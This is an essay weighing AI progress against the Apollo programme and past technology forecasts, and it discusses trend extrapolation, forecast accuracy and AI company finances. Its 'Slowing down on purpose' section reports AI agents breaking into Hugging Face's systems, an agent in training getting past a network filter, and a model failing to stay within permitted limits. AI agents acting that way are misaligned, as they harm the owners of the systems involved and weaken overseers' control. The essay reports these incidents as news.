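AI had famous demonstrations of its own long before Astra. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM refused and retired the machine. Like the United States after it won the race to the Moon, IBM already had the publicity it wanted and saw little reason to pay for another match.

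Computer chess nevertheless kept improving without Deep Blue. In 2006 a program running on an ordinary personal computer beat the next undisputed world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and within a few years mobile phones could play at grandmaster level. The first success was therefore a good guide to the future of chess programs, though not to anything else, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

IBM's next major demonstration was Watson, a system that answered questions in ordinary language. In February 2011 it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against the show's two most successful players. *AGI Progress Report*, an essay arguing that the latest AI models are still far from AGI, opens with a picture of that victory. After the win, IBM tried to sell Watson to hospitals, particularly for advising on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on one such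 project and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

Watson could find the answer to a quiz question in a large collection of text, but a hospital needed it to read messy medical records, weigh incomplete evidence and avoid rare but serious mistakes. IBM's managers treated its success at quiz questions as evidence of how it would perform in a hospital.

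IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for one game and spent years preparing Watson for one quiz, whereas Astra can write software, fill in tax forms and prove theorems without a separate version for each. Its successes are therefore better evidence of breadth than IBM's were. But its scores range from nearly perfect on one set of games to 41.4 per cent on office automation, so success in one field is still an unreliable guide to success in another.

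### Where the comparison with Apollo fails

Everyone could agree when Apollo had succeeded. Critics could argue that it was a waste of money, but they had to accept that it had worked. A claim that AGI has been achieved depends on a definition of AGI, so a person who rejects the definition can reject the claim without disputing any test results.

AI is also easier to preserve than Apollo was, because a trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers that a company can store and copy exactly. When NASA stopped ordering the Saturn V, much of the knowledge of how to build it disappeared with the workers and suppliers. If OpenAI stopped all research tomorrow, it could still run Astra in ten years, provided it kept the file, the supporting software and suitable computers. A company can withdraw a model or restrict its use, as OpenAI has done with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities,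 but it can reverse that decision much more easily than NASA could restart a factory.

Some of AI's results remain useful even if the model is no longer available. Once a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians can use it forever without paying to prove the theorem again. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI proof, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Apollo's rock samples and measurements have also lasted, but they did not make the next landing any cheaper.

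The price of repeating an AI result has often fallen very quickly, while there was no comparable fall in the price of lunar flights after 1969. In December 2024 o3 drew attention with its scores on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in which a model works out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The cheaper of its two settings scored 75.7 per cent, at about $20 a task by the first estimate and $200 by a later one. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at 52 cents a task. The price had fallen by a factor of about forty or nearly four hundred, depending on the estimate for o3.

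This comparison somewhat favors AI. Companies had more than a year to improve their models on a well-known kind of puzzle, so a low price on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't mean every task of similar difficulty became cheaper by the same amount. New and harder tests are also expensive at first. Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

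## Forecasting from one milestone and forecasting from a trend

A forecaster can argue from a single event, such as the first Moon landing, or from a series of measurements over many years. A series contains more information, but it can also mislead. For example, the top speed of human travel was one of the most impressive trends in technology in the early 1960s, but it has not risen since 1969.

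### The speed curve

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published a well-known version of the curve in an essay in May 1961. In an excerpt, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he writes that staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve in 1953 to persuade people that spaceflight was coming. He says officers used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959. But Stine wrote his account after both events, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1953 would be.

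The table's speeds up to 1947 come from Stine, and some, including the train's, are doubtful. The last two speeds come from collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026).

| Date | Vehicle | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 BC | Horse | 30 mph |
| 1905 | Express train | 128 mph |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 mph |
| 1947 | Rocket plane | About 700 mph |
| April 1961 | Vostok 1, the first crewed spacecraft | About 17,500 mph |
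| May 1969 | Apollo 10 | 24,791 mph |
| April 2026 | Artemis II | 24,664 mph |

Apollo 10's crew, who flew around the Moon two months before the first landing, still hold the human speed record. Artemis II's crew came within 127 mph of it.

Stine predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and added that this might be too conservative. Later accounts often understate his prediction, saying that the curve passed the speed of light by about 1982. Ordinary exponential growth would not have produced near-infinite speeds by then. Between 1947 and 1961 the top speed rose about 25-fold, doubling roughly every three years. At that pace, people would have reached the speed of light, about 671 million mph, around 2007.

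Stine got an earlier date because he thought the growth rate itself would keep rising. If the first doubling takes *T* years, and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only *T*/(1 − *r*) years. Stine gave no formula, but if the first doubling takes three years and each later one takes about 14 per cent less time than the one before, the total is 21 years, or 1982 if counted from 1961.

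Like Stine, the futurist Alvin Toffler later trusted the curve. His best-known book, *Future Shock*, came out in 1970, the year after Apollo 10 set the record. Observational Epidemiology's *Back when 50 miles was a long way* (2013) quotes the anthropologist David Graeber, who thought Toffler's use of acceleration was "particularly unfortunate".

### Why the curve flattened

Stine saw that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, until a new kind took over. He expected the pattern to continue, although he admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed. The writer Damien Broderick later described Stine's trends as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories" (Broderick 1997). Horses, trains, aircraft and rockets had each needed their own inventions, and the earlier inventions did not guarantee that another would follow.

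No new vehicle replaced the chemical rocket for carrying crews. The nuclear engine might have replaced it on long journeys, but the government never paid for a test flight. Even that engine would have been far too slow to match Stine's curve.

But speeds plateaued mainly because nobody paid to send people anywhere that required going faster. Apollo 10's crew reached their top speed while falling back to Earth from the Moon, and any crew coming home from the Moon arrives at about the same speed. Beating the record by a wide margin would take a longer journey, such as a return from Mars, or a needlessly fast one. Between Apollo 17 in December 1972 and Artemis II in April 2026, governments sent crews only to low Earth orbit, where 17,500 mph is enough. Stine plotted speed against time, but speed had increased because armies, airlines and governments wanted faster travel and paid for it.

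The speed of light would eventually have stopped the curve, but Apollo 10 travelled at less than one twenty-thousandth of that speed, so this limit can't explain why the record has stood since 1969. Uncrewed spacecraft have gone much faster. According to IFLScience's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records*, NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached 394,736 mph, about sixteen times Apollo 10's speed, helped by the gravity of Venus and the Sun.

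People have continued to extend the speed curve since it flattened. The Technium, a technology blog, reports that George Whitesides, then head of Virgin Galactic, showed an audience the plateau and said vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes the astrophysicist René Heller's growth law for speed, which runs from an 1804 locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe, moving at 17 km per second in 2015. Voyager had reached roughly that speed by about 1980, so dating the point to 2015 hides 35 years without much change.

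Another of Stine's curves did better. He predicted that by 1970 computers would have four billion circuits, his estimate for the human brain. In *PREDICTION*, a mailing-list post about the essay, Sullivan (1996) points out that no computer had human-level intelligence in 1970 or 1996, but credits Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power. Computers passed four billion circuits decades late, but the trend continued. In 1961, readers could not have told from the shapes of the two curves which one would last.

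### What one milestone says about the next

Many experts overestimated how quickly space exploration would advance after Apollo 11, but they had underestimated it after Sputnik. According to an editor's note to Stine's essay, I. M. Levitt, who ran a planetarium in Philadelphia, responded to Sputnik by predicting a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Two years later, it correctly predicted that people would be in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

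A rate of progress can't be calculated from a single milestone, and a handful of milestones is not much better. The first person reached orbit three and a half years after Sputnik, and the first crewed Moon landing followed a little over eight years later. Someone who averaged those two gaps in July 1969 would have expected the next major milestone in about 1975.

A milestone shows that something is possible and gives a first idea of its cost. It can also help predict events that need the same equipment and are already funded. Apollo 11 made another landing within months very likely, because NASA had already paid for the rocket, the lander and the training. It was a poor guide to the date of a Mars landing, which needed vehicles that nobody had ordered. Similarly, an AI model's first proof of an open mathematical conjecture makes more such proofs likely soon. It is much weaker evidence about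 when AI could run a research laboratory, which requires other abilities and other people's permission.

### Two trends in AI

Many AI forecasters therefore rely on a series of measurements, such as METR's time horizons, which track the length of task that a model can complete. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon at 50 per cent success had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute, using the 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

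These differences matter a lot once someone extends the trend. METR warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The table starts from that limit and shows how long it would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work:

| Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months |
| 4 months | 14 months |
| 196 days | 22 months |
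| 12 months | 41 months |

The strongest model METR had measured by May was already at the 16-hour limit. Until METR has enough longer tasks, it could miss the start of a slowdown or of a further acceleration. Most of the tasks also involve software and have clear results that a computer can score, so a month-long horizon would not mean that a model could do a month's work in every job.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader because it combines the results of many tests on one scale. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that progress sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, and estimates that the top score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points don't measure an amount of anything, so the index has no doubling time. Forecasters can use the yearly gains to judge whether progress is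 steady, but not to work out how many more jobs a model could do.

Both series are better than Stine's in one respect, since they compare many similar systems instead of putting horses and rockets in the same trend. But forecasters can still repeat Stine's mistake of assuming that growth will keep accelerating. If the next doubling of the time horizon took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. AI progress may be accelerating, particularly if AI helps with its own development. But this kind of forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 per cent, which a few years of data can't establish.

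### Whether the inputs can keep growing

AI models, like vehicles, improve because people work on them. Companies use more computing power, hire more researchers and find better methods. If the computing power used to train the largest models grows fourfold each year, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that these inputs can't keep growing at their recent rate, and he expected shortages of money, chips, electricity and researchers to slow them by around 2030. By then, he thought, AI would either be capable enough to drive further progress itself or improve much more slowly.

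Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. Part of his argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. At first this used a tiny share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it accounts for a large share, another tenfold increase raises the total cost nearly tenfold. Companies have also improved results by letting models reason for longer, but they pay for the extra computing every time someone uses the model. On this view, some of the acceleration since 2024 came from a new method's early gains and will not recur. Stine's vehicles followed a similar pattern, with each new kind improving fastest in its early years.

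One reply is that better methods let companies get the same result from less computing power, although finding them also takes researchers and experiments. Another is that AI could do more of the research itself, so the work could keep growing even when companies can't hire enough people. A third is that the slowdown has not appeared yet, since Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. That doesn't refute Todd or Ord, who both put the slowdown later than that.

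Even if they are right, inputs would still grow, only more slowly, whereas Apollo's funding fell. If the time horizon's doubling time rose from four months to twelve, the month-long horizon in the table would come a little over two years later. A forecaster who accepts the input argument should therefore expect later dates, but would need a separate reason to expect progress to stop.

### How trend forecasts have scored

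*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) tested whether trends are a better basis for forecasting than expert opinion. The study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, nearly all of them published between the 1960s and 1990. Each forecast was for at least ten years ahead. Researchers could check 435 of them, on subjects from population to technology.

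A forecast counted as correct if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted waiting time. If someone writing in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Where forecasters had given a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. About 35 per cent of the forecasts passed:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
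| Judging a trend without a numerical model | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Two other methods had only seven and eight forecasts, too few to judge. By subject, forecasts about population did best, at 41 per cent, followed by technology at 37 per cent, while those about the economy did worst, at under 20 per cent. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten.

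Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from RAND's 1964 study, so the apparently large gap between trends and experts rests on a single set of panels and is weak evidence about experts in general. Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which would have been right 21 per cent of the time. The statistics don't support this for the experts, who scored below 21 per cent, because the test only failed to show that they were worse than chance.

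The finding that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late should also be read with care. Mullins could measure the error in years only for events that had happened. Of the 58 expert forecasts in that part of the analysis, 19 had come true, on average about six years earlier than predicted. The average excludes forecasts of events that never happened, such as a lunar base by 1984, and these include the most overoptimistic ones.

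Forecasts that extend a trend can also fail because the trend was badly chosen. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, puts Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent, far below the 86 per cent that admirers have claimed. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year. Stine had drawn a similar curve in 1961 and concluded that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents.

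Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of a curve and didn't sufficiently consider what produced it. In 2001, for instance, chip engineers already expected the fastest gains in computer performance to end soon. Luu did the grading himself and chose his examples of good forecasters from memory, so his percentages are rough. But his explanation also fits the speed curve, because nobody could judge that curve properly without asking who would pay for the next vehicle.

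### How other writers use the space case

*Promising The Moon* (2014), by Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the lack of lunar colonies is not a sign that technology has stalled. Alexander writes that people imagine something impressive, predict it will exist in fifty years, and then look for someone to blame when it doesn't, even though hardly anyone has worked on it. He argues that technology usually advances through steps that are useful or profitable in themselves. He compares space with Antarctica, which is much easier to live in and still has no cities. He attributes the end of the Moon flights to the end of the race with the Soviet Union.

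In 2019 Alexander added a note saying that the essay was wrong about technology in general, because later research had found strong evidence of a slowdown since 1970. The correction doesn't affect his explanation of the Moon flights, which could have ended for lack of a motive whether or not other technologies were slowing down.

A fictional timeline of AI, written in 2025, also opens with Apollo 17. In it, AI takes over most office work within a few years but never becomes much more intelligent than a clever person, because that would need more computing power than anyone can supply. The Moon flights ended for political reasons rather than at a technical limit, which weakens the comparison. The story also has AI barely able to contribute to research in 2027, which fits poorly with Astra's proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026. The timeline is more useful as a reminder that AI could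 change working life enormously and still fall short of its developers' hopes.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a technology can keep improving without reaching a particular goal. He compares current AI to early aircraft, which transformed war, trade and travel, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Improving aircraft would never have taken anyone there. Engineers had to develop rockets, which work on different principles. If he is right, scores on AI tests could keep rising for decades without leading to human-level intelligence. But the analogy assumes that current methods can't reach it, which is the point in dispute, and Brooks admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy.

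Brooks also published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since, which few forecasters do. Many give a date before which he thought an event would not happen. The table shows some of the predictions with his latest verdicts, from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026) and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026).

| Event | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
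|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI | 2023 to 2027 | Correct; large language models, in 2023 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
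| People on Mars using cargo sent ahead | Not before 2032 | Doubts that anyone will land before 2040 |
| A permanent colony on Mars | Not before 2036 | Not before 2050 |

In 2018 these Mars dates seemed very pessimistic next to SpaceX's, but Brooks now calls them "wildly optimistic". His record is a useful corrective to company timetables, but it is less impressive as evidence of accuracy, because a prediction of "not before 2032" is correct if the event happens in 2033, in 2090 or never. Someone who gave late dates for everything would score well without knowing which technologies were about to advance quickly.

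Brooks admits that he missed the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, which he works out as growth of 38 per cent a year. About half of those launches were for SpaceX itself, mostly to build its satellite internet network. The number of people travelling to orbit worldwide showed no such trend, with 30 in 2021 and 28 in 2025.

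## Whether paying customers will keep AI from stalling as Apollo did

Lunar flights ended when the US government, their only customer, stopped paying for them. AI already has millions of paying customers, including both people and companies. Their payments now cover nearly all the costs of Anthropic, a leading AI company, but only about half those of OpenAI, another leading company. The data centres that AI depends on cost far more than the two companies earn. Other businesses, lenders and shareholders pay for most of the data centres, and they could stop, as Congress did with Apollo.

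### What customers paid in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its figures for July to September are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), but it filed them with the US securities regulator. OpenAI is still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and other reports attribute its figures to unnamed people who knew what it had told investors on a call on 10 November.

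| July to September 2026 | Anthropic (unaudited) | OpenAI (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Almost 3 times as much |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Revenue multiplied by four | $68 billion | $40 billion |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, so the table shows only roughly how far Anthropic is ahead.

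The last row is a simple run rate. Published run rates for OpenAI are higher and disagree with each other. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that unnamed sources put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says the company told investors in November that it had ended September with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue much better, because a $70 billion run rate would mean about $5.8 billion of revenue in September, leaving about $2.1 billion a month for July and August, less than OpenAI averaged in the spring. The higher figure may count something other than revenue already earned.

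Both companies have many customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Around 250 of them each brought in at least $10 million. These counts don't show how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on a few very large buyers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users in total.

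### Why AI could keep its funding

AI has so many buyers that no single decision could end its income the way decisions by Nixon and Congress ended lunar flights. A recession could still make thousands of companies cut back at once, but some would probably keep paying for the most useful services.

Competition also pushes companies to keep going. The United States could relax after Apollo 11 because everyone agreed that it had won, but there is no agreed point at which a company or country wins at AI. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 and recovered with new models and aggressive price cuts. Governments compete too. The United States, for example, prohibits the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. But rivalry between states is not enough by itself, since both the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on sending people to the Moon.

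Serving one more customer costs an AI company very little compared with developing a model. Figures in the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) imply that Anthropic's spending on computing fell from about $1.49 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to $0.58 a year later. These amounts probably include training new models, so the marginal cost of serving a customer should be lower still. Anthropic says that its customers want more computing than it can supply, whereas Apollo had no customers waiting to buy seats on further flights.

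Finally, the revenue can pay for the next model. Anthropic's revenue fell only $567 million short of its $17.5 billion in operating costs, which should include its research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit. At its current size, the company can roughly cover its costs from revenue, which Apollo never could.

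### Who pays for the data centres

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of it before December 2030. That half averages more than $105 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion. The $895 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes. Revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. At the third quarter's pace, revenue would still pass $105 billion a year within months, but the commitments would remain if growth slowed much further.

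The largest spenders are the *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the biggest data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their forecasts of capital spending, which goes mainly on buildings, chips and other equipment. The cash figures in the table come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending.

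| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion of cash left over. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012.

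Most of this money comes from the companies' own operations rather than from investors. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that these four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Operations therefore covered about 86 per cent. But much of that cash came from products other than AI, such as search advertising, online shopping and office software. AI could even weaken search advertising, since Google's AI answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search results, as its managers admit.

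The part that comes from investors may grow. The same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they generate. Colette Kress, interim head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has forecast spending of about $1.3 trillion by the five largest, according to the German report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). Nvidia sells them chips, so she has an interest in a high forecast.

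By November many investors had doubts. In a Bank of America survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to spend more. The four companies in the table had lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results. But on 19 November investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic's stock-market launch, the largest on record. The shares closed 17 per cent above the launch price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

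Some of the investors also sell to the AI companies. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google among the buyers in a separate $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares. Anthropic buys chips or computing from several of them. Chipmakers therefore fund part of the demand for chips, so AI's sources of funding are less independent of one another than they look.

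President Johnson later wrote that Apollo had never been a true national commitment, because supporters had to justify it and win money for it "year after year". OpenAI's position is the most similar to Apollo's. It loses almost $11 billion a quarter, about as much as the first instalment of its latest funding round, and has postponed its stock-market launch until 2027. Anthropic is better protected. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before its own launch, and its shareholders can sell their shares but can't take the money back from the company.

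### What buyers get for their money

Customers will not keep paying indefinitely for something that doesn't help them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profits stayed at 37 per cent.

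This could mean that companies are buying AI out of enthusiasm, or that profits take time to appear. New software often costs money before staff learn to use it well. Companies may also struggle to measure the effect of a tool that saves many people a few minutes each. If the share stayed flat for several more years, delayed profits and measurement problems would be much less convincing explanations.

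So far buyers seem willing to wait. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and 73 per cent expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, while none planned a cut. But they answered before the doubts of November, and technology executives may be more committed to AI than the finance directors who approve their budgets.

### Apollo as a "social bubble"

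Enthusiasm can lead people to fund a project that its returns do not justify. Monika Gisler and Didier Sornette argue in *Bubbles in Society* that this happened with Apollo. In finance, a bubble occurs when expectations of rising prices push an asset's price far above its worth. Sornette had already extended the term in *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) to any project in which excessive hopes lead to unreasonable investment and effort. In such a bubble, supporters encourage one another, others join because respected figures have, and everyone focuses more on the possible gains than on the risks.

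Their first evidence is the money Congress gave Apollo: $160 million for fiscal year 1962, nearly $3 billion for 1966 and only $601 million for 1972. Congress kept increasing the budget even when success looked doubtful. In 1963 a study put the chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade at about one in ten, and *The New York Times* declared the programme in crisis, but Apollo's budget for fiscal year 1964 was still nearly four times the previous year's.

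Gisler and Sornette also describe how the enthusiasm spread. As vice president, Johnson gathered supporters in Congress and business and promised economic benefits that several economists doubted. Endorsements from powerful people made it easier for others to agree. At its peak, the programme employed 400,000 people and involved 20,000 companies. Some participants accepted extreme personal risk. John Stapp, an Air Force researcher, had broken bones and damaged his eyes while testing on himself how much sudden deceleration a body could survive. The astronaut Virgil Grissom said in 1965 that the conquest of space was "worth the risk of life", and died two years later in a fire during a launch rehearsal.

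They conclude that Apollo produced many innovations, but often at a cost out of proportion to the returns, and that it had little support once the excitement faded. They allow that the returns may still be positive in the long run.

Gisler and Sornette's evidence of a bubble is stronger for officials and engineers than for the public. They cite polls from 1964 in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans favoured a landing, but in polls that mentioned the cost, a majority usually opposed it. Stapp's experiments are weak evidence of a bubble because he began them in 1947, long before Apollo. The study also relies on history and polls and does not calculate Apollo's returns. If the government was paying to beat the Soviet Union, as Kennedy said in private, it succeeded in 1969, and spending could have risen and fallen as it did without anyone being overenthusiastic.

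*Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (Sornette, 2014) argues that societies are usually too cautious and that bubbles lead them to attempt large projects they would otherwise avoid, so Sornette does not use "bubble" as a criticism. In the British railway boom of the 1840s and the internet boom that ended in 2000, which he gives as examples, many investors lost money but the railways and networks remained useful.

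AI spending has some features of a bubble. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst quoted by The Korea Times, said that some buyers of Anthropic shares may simply have been afraid of missing out. The main difference from Apollo is that customers already use the product. That doesn't rule out a bubble, because the railways also had passengers. But if investors lost confidence, companies could go on selling their existing models, at least until the chips wore out. They would have much more trouble paying for a larger, more expensive model.

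### Paying for products and paying for AGI

Satellite owners bought launches for decades without paying for anyone to go to the Moon, and AI customers might likewise pay for useful models without paying for AGI. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for work such as invoice processing and data entry, at half the price of two of its other models. A company that wants its invoices processed gains little from a model that could run a research laboratory.

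An AI company deciding whether to develop a better model has to consider how much revenue it would add, which may be far less than the company's total revenue. Suppose the new model costs $30 billion to develop, and the company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for computing. The company then needs $60 billion in extra sales to recover the development cost before an even newer model replaces this one. If most customers were happy with the old model, the company could be very profitable and still have no commercial reason to build the new one.

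So far, however, better models have sold well. Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026 partly because of its coding tool, and new models helped OpenAI recover. Building better communications satellites did not bring a Moon base any nearer, but improving AI products is more closely related to AGI research. A model that can complete longer programming tasks, for example, is both a better product and, on most views, a step towards AGI.

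Nobody knows how long product development and AGI research will overlap. Once several models can do a job reliably, customers can choose the cheapest. This pressure has already affected Anthropic, which estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Competition forces companies to develop better models, but it also reduces the revenue they need to do so.

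If customers would not pay for the last steps to AGI, investors or governments might. Investors would be betting on profits from a product nobody had yet sold. A government might pay for military or political reasons, as the US government did for Apollo, but AI would then depend on a customer that could stop paying once it had what it wanted.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also slow down for safety reasons while demand is growing. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI tightened its controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

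OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training had got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop all other training of its most capable models, and would also stop testing them and running them with tools, until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

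OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the same quarter, so a lack of customers did not cause these pauses. The August pause is over and the large training run has restarted, but the October release of GPT-6.1 Terra is not evidence that training of the most capable models has resumed or that GPT-6.1 Astra will appear. Terra is a cheaper model for routine work, and its release shows only that OpenAI was still launching products.

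Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to slow down. In a September essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argues that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to train and release its models, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Keeping that promise could be expensive, because Anthropic must pay for the computing it has reserved whether or not it is training a model. But while customers want more than it can supply, it could use some of that computing to serve them.

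After a fire killed Grissom and two other astronauts in January 1967, NASA paused crewed Apollo flights for safety until October 1968. It kept most of its funding, redesigned the spacecraft and landed on the Moon nine months after crewed flights resumed. But the fire damaged confidence in NASA when Congress was already looking for savings. A safety pause can therefore be harmless to a programme even when the accident that led to it reduces support for it. The Korea Times suggests that anxiety about AI helped Democrats sceptical of data centres in the November 2026 elections. If politicians stopped companies from building data centres, AI progress could slow even if customers still wanted to pay.

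### Signs to watch

| What to watch | Evidence that progress will keep its funding | Evidence of a stall | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | It grows along with use | It falls for several quarters while use still grows | Record third quarter; most fund managers surveyed expect a cut somewhere |
| Money for new models | Revenue covers their development | Companies need new investors every year | Anthropic is near break-even; OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue |
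| Customers' profits | More companies report a gain | The share stays flat and budgets shrink | Flat at 37 per cent; no surveyed executive planned a cut |
| What customers choose | They pay extra for the most capable models | Cheap models take most new sales | Demand for both |
| After a safety pause | Larger training runs resume | Companies resume only cheaper products | OpenAI's largest run restarted in August; the pause announced in September was broader |

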